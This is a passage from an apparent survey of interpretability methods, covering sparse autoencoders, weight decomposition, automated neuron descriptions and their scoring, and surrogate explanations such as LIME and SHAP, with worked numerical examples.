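More recent work suggests that the disagreement between runs is partly superficial. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared runs across several models and types of autoencoder. The features that reappeared across runs accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they reflected structure that did reappear, which each run divided differently. The adding network shows how this can happen. Each of its frequencies occupies a plane, and any two axes at right angles in that plane describe it equally well, so two runs could find the same plane but describe it with different axes. In that case,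 the plane is a better candidate for an element than either axis.

Agreement between runs would still not prove that the features are the model's own. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement as a precondition, because nobody can check a dictionary against a model's true concepts without already knowing them. Researchers can make this check only on artificial data, which they generate from features they have chosen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder this way. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance, which is more than the minimum Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but a good reconstruction is clearly weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

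### A practical test at Google DeepMind

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested this by trying to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, and published the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if the features were close to the model's own concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them should detect harmful intent and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. It should therefore also work on unfamiliar prompts.

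Smith and colleagues trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals, and the jailbreaks in the test did not appear in training. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, such as one that only asked the model to put a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

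For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers based on a single feature did worse. Those with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but fell short of the probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to do best. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations helped, but not enough to match the probe.

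Part of the problem was that the autoencoders had lost information. Linear probes trained on rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored at most about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.039 to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Small reconstruction errors can therefore matter more in a new situation. These findings, together with other disappointing results, led the team to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

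The experiment does not show why the features did worse. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent for the autoencoder to find, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test is weak evidence of a dictionary's quality, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues removed features related to gender from a classifier that predicted people's occupations, without needing any data that separated gender from occupation. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

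### Features as a way to discover things

The features did help the DeepMind team find flaws in its data. While looking for the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before making the comparison, and the corrections also benefited the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well, though they do not rule out other uses for autoencoders.

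Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Such a division is often enough for discovery. Once someone has noticed the question marks, they can check the data directly, whether or not another dictionary would have contained the same feature. The recommendation also fits Zednik's definition, under which an element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain something else. The Arabic feature meets that definition even if a larger dictionary would split it.

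But a dictionary like this cannot show that a model lacks a particular feature. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and so confirm, for example, that it would never lie. If one run can miss more than half of the features that another run finds, the absence of a deception feature from a dictionary is very weak evidence that the model lacks one. Decomposition also requires that the elements together account for the model's behaviour, which a partial list does not do. Marks thinks vague and approximate interpretations can still have most of the value of exact ones, so he finds these results less discouraging than do people who were relying on a complete list.

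### Decomposing the weights instead

Another response is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. The weights determine how the model computes one set of activations from the previous one, and even a perfect dictionary of activations would leave those steps unexplained. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this gap makes it hard to edit a model precisely or to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

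Their method divides each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given an input x, the first piece calculates the number v₁ · x, which measures how well x matches the pattern v₁, and outputs the pattern u₁ multiplied by that number. The other pieces work the same way. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

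Countless sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method imposes further conditions. On any given input, as few pieces as possible should be necessary, and ablating the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. There are too many combinations to test, so during training the method searches for the ones that change the output most. The commenter on Drori's pruning experiments had recommended something similar.

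The ablation condition should also discourage splitting. Suppose a model processes all mathematical text in one way, but a decomposition assigns this computation to one piece for algebra and another for geometry. If each piece performs half the computation, ablating the geometry piece makes the model worse at algebra, so algebra needs that piece too. If each performs all of it, the model repeats the computation whenever both pieces are present. Only a single shared piece gives the right output in every combination. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is not tested this way, because its training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

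Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They report that its pieces showed less splitting than those from the activation-based methods they compared, and were about as easy to interpret. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. Many pieces spanned several heads, so heads, like neurons, may be the wrong elements to analyze. Two pieces, for example, together detected the word "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

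That edit is a stronger test than a good reconstruction, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have led to a different result. But the model is tiny compared with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers made the comparisons with other methods themselves. They say that pieces meeting all their conditions would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that a realistic network has such mechanisms.

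*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two approaches by learning features and pieces of the weights together, so that each piece reads or writes particular features. This makes it easier to say what a piece does. But if the features depend on the dictionary size or the random initialization, as they do in sparse autoencoders, the pieces may too.

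## Predicting when a single neuron fires

People may not need to find exactly the right elements if they can reliably predict what the existing ones will do, just as a sailor can use a tide table without knowing what causes tides. In a language model, the obvious thing to predict is when a neuron fires, meaning when its activation is above zero.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried this at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

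### One call to describe, another to predict

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short excerpts and recorded its neurons' activations. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 some of the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activation for each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". In a separate call, known as the simulation step, GPT-4 received only this description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

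Neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts might contain no firings. The main scores therefore come from ten excerpts per neuron, five where the neuron is very active and five chosen at random.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a more demanding score that Bills and colleagues also tried. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2 XL's output changes:

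score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation).

A score of 1 means the replacement made no difference, and 0 means the predictions were no better than always using the average. Calculating this score took a lot of computing power, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### How well GPT-4 did

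OpenAI's announcement of the work says that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons.

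Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and fell sharply for neurons in larger models. Humans did better than GPT-4 both at writing descriptions and at predicting activations from them. People also preferred the descriptions with higher scores, which suggests that the scores reflect what people consider a good description.

Because superposition can make single neurons hard to describe, Bills and colleagues looked for directions in activation space that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the procedure selects directions for the same score used to judge them, so the higher average does not show that GPT-2 XL uses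 these directions.

### Working out a score by hand

Suppose a neuron's true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and someone predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0 for the true activations and −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2 for the predictions. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

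(4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0) / √(48 × 80) = 60 / 61.97 ≈ 0.97.

The neuron fired twice, and the prediction missed one of the two firings, yet the score is nearly perfect. Other predictions for the same tokens show why:

| Predicted activations | Correlation | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Misses the weak firing |
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 5 | 0.79 | Finds both firings but makes them equally strong |
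| 10, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.53 | Misses the weak firing and adds a false one |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.00 | Misses the strong firing |
| 0, 0, 16, 0, 4 | 1.00 | Makes both firings twice too strong |

The score depends mostly on the strongest activations. A prediction that finds both a strong and a weak firing can score lower than one that finds only the strong one, and doubling every predicted activation doesn't lower the score. False firings lower the score only if the test excerpts contain text that would lead someone to predict them.

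The choice of excerpts also makes the task easier. A neuron is much more active on five of the ten excerpts than on most text, so predictions can score well by identifying those excerpts without finding the right tokens in them. Chen tried a rule that ignores both the description and the text and predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts in OpenAI's files, which are always the ones where the neuron is most active. The rule averaged 0.227 on the 400 neurons, more than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 did not know the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. But the result shows that even a score above GPT-4's average does not prove that anyone can predict single firings.

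### False alarms, missed firings and causal effect

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To find false alarms, they had another language model write sentences containing words that fit the description. To find missed firings, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them.

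The neurons fired on only 64% of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The descriptions still did far better than ones paired with random neurons, scoring 0.56 rather than zero on a measure that combines the two percentages. This test is stricter than the original one because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

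Huang and colleagues explain how a description with so many errors can score highly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it covers.

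They then tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2 XL's answers in the way their descriptions suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers did this with groups of neurons, for tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those described as responding to numbers had more effect, but far less than neurons chosen directly for firing on the relevant tokens. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

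The descriptions could still be right about when neurons fire, because a neuron can respond to years without much influencing the answer. OpenAI had acknowledged that its method left out the effects of a neuron's firing. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the description would be the same in either case.

A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the text researchers search. Chen notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this in a 2021 study of BERT, a language model from Google. A neuron in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept while encoding something much more complex, partly because any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. For instance, a neuron that responds to both rivers and interest rates would look like a river neuron to someone who searched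 only travel writing.

Ordinary language also makes predictions harder to check. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the words "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether pasta counts as food related to pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead. That would make them precise, but people would need technical training to read them.

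### Cheaper ways to score a description

Simulation takes a lot of computation because it requires a prediction for every token. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, it also tends to favour descriptions that are too broad. The group gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case but also many in which the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is always right but misses the cases with "won't".

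Researchers now often use simpler tests, mainly on features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In detection, a language model is given the description and an excerpt, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model classifies whether they fit the description. In another method, a language model writes new text from the description, and researchers check whether the feature is active on that text.

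These tests cover only when a feature is active. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also tested what a feature does. They had a model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" three times, once with the feature amplified and twice with other random features amplified. If the description is right about the feature's effect, a reader should be able to tell which continuation was produced with that feature amplified. *Circuit Insights* (2025) likewise recommends several tests, because simulation misses many of the ways a description can fail.

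The simpler tests can also be flawed. Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their descriptions. The active examples were 17-token excerpts, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, regardless of the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. This measure averages the accuracy on active and inactive examples, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

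The website does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. The rule's accuracy was lower, at 0.880, when the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random. The language models usually did not follow the rule in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. They may therefore have been judging the descriptions as intended, but a high fuzzing score on such examples is weak evidence that a description is good.

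### Scores in 2026

Chen also scored features on ordinary web text, cut at random so that position gave no clues. As a check, Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. One of the predicting models was Jev, a commercial system that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The table compares these results with those for GPT-2 XL's neurons and with an experiment from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026).

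| Elements | Model making the predictions | Average correlation | With shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | 0.160 | – |
| 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| 49 features, GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| 49 features, GPT-2 Small | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| About 250 features, Pythia-160M | Gemini Flash | 0.567 to 0.705 | – |

The scores with shuffled descriptions are close to zero, so the real descriptions contain information about when an element is active. But the other scores are hard to compare because the test texts differ. Jev's average for the same 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts but 0.331 on ordinary text. The range for Pythia-160M comes from four collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code.

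Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether such scores are stable enough to use for comparing sparse autoencoders. They rescored features from Pythia-160M and a larger model, Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next.

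Simulation had a reliability of 0.86 for Pythia-160M and 0.93 for Apertus-8B when only the wording of the descriptions changed. With new random sets of active examples, its reliability fell to about zero for both models. Detection was the most stable method overall, but its reliability across random draws was only 0.18 and 0.07. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

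The average scores were fairly stable, so researchers can still estimate how predictable the features are as a group. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than chance would predict. Rankings were more consistent in Chen's results, where Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the website's excerpts and on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73). Chen used the same descriptions both times, which may explain part of the difference.

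Someone who wants to rely on a prediction about one particular element, such as a feature for deception, needs to know that the description of that element is accurate. A good average score doesn't establish this, and the current scores may depend heavily on which examples the software happened to pick.

### From single neurons to the whole model

Even if predictions for single neurons were much better, they might not be enough to predict the model's output. Small errors can matter if the output depends on a small difference between large numbers. Suppose a model answers "yes" if neuron A's activation is greater than neuron B's, and the true values are 100 and 98. Someone who predicts 98 for A and 99 for B is off by only 2% and about 1%, but predicts the wrong answer.

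Errors can also add up across many neurons. Suppose the next step adds the activations of all 6,400 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 XL, and each prediction is off by 0.1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the total will typically be off by 0.1 × √6,400 = 8. If every prediction is too low, the total will be off by 640. Descriptions that miss weak firings make predictions too low, and the correlation score barely penalises this. As in the adding network, some of the errors would cancel in a real model, but nobody can tell how much from the individual neurons' scores.

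Interactions between neurons remain a problem even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose a small model classifies film reviews with two neurons. One fires on words of praise such as "good" but not on "bad", and the other fires on "not".

| Review | Praise neuron | "Not" neuron | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | fires | silent | favourable |
| not good | fires | fires | unfavourable |
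| bad | silent | silent | unfavourable |
| not bad | silent | fires | favourable |

The verdict is favourable when exactly one neuron fires. If the four reviews are equally common, knowing about only one neuron does not help predict the verdict, because half of the reviews are favourable whether that neuron fires or not. A person needs to know about both neurons and the rule that combines them, but the descriptions do not include the rule.

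Suppose the person knows the rule but predicts each neuron correctly only 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will predict the output correctly if they are right about both neurons or wrong about both, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the output instead depended on whether an odd number of ten neurons fired, they would be right (1 + 0.8¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. This is an extreme case, because a mistake about any one neuron reverses the predicted output. If the output were a majority vote, a few mistakes usually wouldn't change it.

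Greif argues more generally that a person could know the rules each element follows and how it interacts with the others, and still find the interactions as a whole too complex to follow. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and the effect of a pair can depend on other neurons. Most pairs probably matter little on any one input, but a reader can't tell from a list of descriptions which ones do matter.

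The most direct test is to put the predictions back into the model and see whether it still works. Bills and colleagues tried this with their more demanding score, but for one neuron at a time, so the score cannot detect errors that build up across neurons. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports an attempt to replace many elements of Pythia-160M at once. The researchers first replaced one layer of neurons with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer using features that are rarely active. They then replaced some of the transcoder's feature activations with predictions based on written descriptions.

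The transcoder alone, without any descriptions, raised the model's loss to about its level a quarter of the way through training. Replacing the real feature activations with predictions could only raise it further. The researchers rewrote only one layer because they expected that rewriting all of them at once would make the model unusable.

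## Simple models that imitate a classifier

The last remedy on Greif's list is to interpret a model using another model, called a surrogate model. To build the most basic kind, someone runs the original on many inputs, records its outputs and trains a simpler model to reproduce them. This works without access to the original's internals, so the original can be a neural network, a random forest or a secret formula, as long as someone can run it.

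A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the original on a stated set of inputs. This differs from accuracy, which is how often a model is right about the world, so a faithful surrogate also copies the original's mistakes. If a classifier is right in 80% of cases and a surrogate gives the same yes-or-no answer in 90%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

### Turning a model into a tree

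A global surrogate imitates a whole model. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an early method for building one, TREPAN, in 1996. It builds a decision tree that imitates a trained neural network. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because every split divides the records. If a tree starts with 10,000 records, ten levels of even splits leave only about ten at each end point. TREPAN generates new inputs that meet the conditions on the path so far and runs the network on them, so it has enough examples to choose the next split.

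TREPAN extends the tree first at the end point where this could raise fidelity the most. To find it, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each end point by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40% of inputs reach an end point and the two disagree on 10% of them, that end point accounts for disagreement on 4% of all inputs. TREPAN would extend it before one that 10% of inputs reach with 30% disagreement, since that is only 3% of all inputs. The user can stop when the tree is as large as anyone is willing to read.

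The philosopher Andrés Páez describes a later example from medicine in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. The tree performed worse than the forest but better than other simple models. Participants in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list.

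### A surrogate worked out by hand

A small example shows what a surrogate can miss. Two models each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can be 0 or 1. One outputs the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The other outputs the exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, like the verdict on the film reviews.

The surrogate is a linear score, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c, with b₁, b₂ and c chosen to minimize the sum of its squared errors. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the best b₁ is the model's average output when x₁ is 1 minus its average output when x₁ is 0. For the product, b₁ is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and b₂ is the same. The surrogate must have the same average output as the model, 0.25, so c = −0.25. For exclusive-or, the average output is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for x₂, so both weights are zero and the surrogate is the constant 0.5.

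| x₁, x₂ | Product | Its surrogate | Exclusive-or | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The surrogate for the product is off by 0.25 on every input, so its squared errors add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The squared differences between the product and its average add up to 0.75. The surrogate therefore accounts for 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds, of the variance. For exclusive-or, both sums are 1, so the surrogate accounts for none of the variance.

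Fidelity also depends on how it is measured. If an output of at least 0.5 counts as "yes", the surrogate for the product classifies all four inputs correctly, although none of its outputs equals the product.

A decision tree can reproduce both models exactly, with three end points for the product and four for exclusive-or. But an algorithm that chooses one split at a time may not find the tree for exclusive-or, because splitting on either variable alone leaves both groups evenly divided between 0 and 1.

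### How LIME explains one prediction

A local surrogate imitates a model only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method for building one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain why a classifier considers a film review favourable, for example, LIME deletes random words from the review to make thousands of variants and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear surrogate g to the classifier f by minimising

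the sum over all variants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original review, so variants closer to the review count more. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the surrogate to K words, such as ten, so that a person can read the result. Finding the best K words exactly would take too much computation, so LIME chooses K words with an approximate method and then fits their weights.

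The same idea works on the two small models. Suppose changing one variable multiplies an input's weight by some factor, and changing both multiplies it by that factor twice. The best linear surrogate then gives x₁ and x₂ the same weight, but this weight depends on the factor and on the input being explained:

| Factor for each changed variable | Product, near (1, 1) | Product, near (0, 0) | Exclusive-or, near (1, 1) | Exclusive-or, near (0, 0) |
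|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −0.82 | 0.82 |

With a factor of 0.1, the surrogate closely matches the effect of changing a single variable. Changing either variable at (1, 1) lowers the product from 1 to 0, while changing one at (0, 0) makes no difference. Even exclusive-or has a useful surrogate near each input, but the surrogate's coefficients near (1, 1) and (0, 0) have opposite signs, so an explanation of one prediction can be completely wrong for another. The results also depend on how quickly the sample weights fall with distance from the input, and nothing in the model determines the right rate. LIME's random sampling adds more variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

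Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words to classify any book or DVD review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of these words. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words, but the researchers could check the explanations only because the classifiers were already easy to interpret.

They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. After they saw LIME explanations highlighting the parts of each picture that were important to the prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so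 some of the change may have come from thinking about the pictures again.

LIME also revealed a flaw that the researchers had not planted. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right 94% of the time on test posts but only 57.3% of the time on web pages about the same subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. People without machine-learning training then used LIME explanations to choose words to delete. Each round of deletions used new people, who took an average of 3.6 minutes each. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. An approximate explanation was enough here because people could check what it suggested by retraining the classifier.

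### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the variables as players and the prediction as the winnings. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's variables one at a time, and credits each variable with the resulting change in the expected output. The credit depends on the order in which the variables are revealed, so SHAP averages each variable's credit over all possible orders.

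The product's average output is 0.25. At (1, 1), learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output to 0.5, and learning that x₂ is also 1 raises it to 1. In this order, x₁ gets 0.25 and x₂ gets 0.5. The credits are reversed if x₂ comes first, so each variable's SHAP value, the average over the two orders, is 0.375. Adding both values to the average output gives the prediction: 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

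In general, the value for variable i is

φᵢ = the sum over all sets S of other variables of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where M is the number of variables, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the variables in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. Exact values are costly to compute for many variables, so software usually estimates them.

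SHAP values are also the coefficients of a local linear surrogate that predicts the model's expected output from which variables are known. Lundberg and Lee worked out how to weight each set of known variables to get this result. With four variables, each set of one or three has a weight of 0.25, and each set of two has a weight of 0.125. The surrogate must also match the model exactly when no variables or all of them are known. LIME's weights usually fall steadily as more of the input changes, so the two methods generally give different results.

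Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, a missing variable must get zero, and if a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much in every combination of variables, that variable's value must not fall. The theorem does not show that SHAP is the only correct method of this type because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it does not determine how to choose v, the expected output when some variables are unknown.

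That choice matters even in the smallest cases. If unknown variables are set to 0 instead of averaged over, each variable in the product gets 0.5 instead of 0.375. Or suppose a model simply outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. If v takes this connection into account, each variable gets 0.25 at (1, 1). The model doesn't use x₂, but x₂ gets half the credit because knowing it reveals x₁. If v treats the variables as independent, x₂ gets nothing, because only variables the model uses can get credit.

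### When explanations disagree

People often use several methods to explain a prediction, and the results may conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One interviewee described a loan denial in which bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

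The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. Two were LIME and a version of SHAP, and the other four used gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in each input. For a neural network trained on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

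For a classifier of news articles, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked patches of similar pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001, so the choice of what to rank may matter as much as the choice of method.

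Some of the measures overstate agreement. The COMPAS data had seven variables, and one measure was the percentage of the top five variables that two methods had in common. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three variables, so the lowest possible score is 60%, and random lists would average about 71%.

Methods can disagree and all be correct, because they measure different things. For the product at (1, 0), changing x₁ has no effect, SHAP gives x₁ a value of 0.125, and the global linear surrogate gives it a weight of 0.5. The first result is the effect of changing x₁ now, the second is how much knowing x₁ moves the expected output on average, and the third is how much x₁ matters across all inputs. A reader cannot tell from a list of important variables which of these was measured. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either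 resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

Agreement between explanation methods is not strong evidence that they are correct. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying certain common conditions tend to give similar results, so two such methods may agree because of their shared assumptions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might reduce confusion, but it changes the model, and the methods could still agree on a wrong answer.

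### What SHAP values leave undetermined

A positive SHAP value for income may not show a rejected applicant whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using the value to infer this can be no better than guessing. Their result also applies to Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the input being explained.

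Both methods are complete, meaning that the values they assign to the variables add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on some reference data. They are also linear in the sense that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, the value assigned to each variable depends only on that variable's function.

Suppose two models score loan applicants on income alone. Both give one applicant a score of 0.6, and both have an average score of 0.5. Completeness then requires attributing 0.1 to income in both models. But near this applicant's income, one model's score might rise with income while the other's falls. The value of 0.1 doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends on scores for people with very different incomes.

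The theorem extends this to many variables. It assumes that a variable can vary over a range near the input, that the reference data include points outside that range, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way nearby and another way elsewhere. Many neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not. Under these assumptions, anyone who uses only the values to decide between two possible local behaviours cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss, because in the worst case the success rates for recognising the two behaviours add up to at most 100%.

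The theorem doesn't cover the small binary models, but they have a similar problem. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 0), the SHAP value of x₁ is positive, although the output is 0 whether x₁ is 1 or 0.

A worst-case result does not show how often the methods fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. In a simple family of one-variable models, the value had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the explanations to judge whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

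One proposal is to answer such questions directly, by changing the variable and running the model again. For ten variables, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect with over 90% probability whether changes of 5% could move the output by more than 1%, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. This answers one question reliably but doesn't make the model easier to understand.

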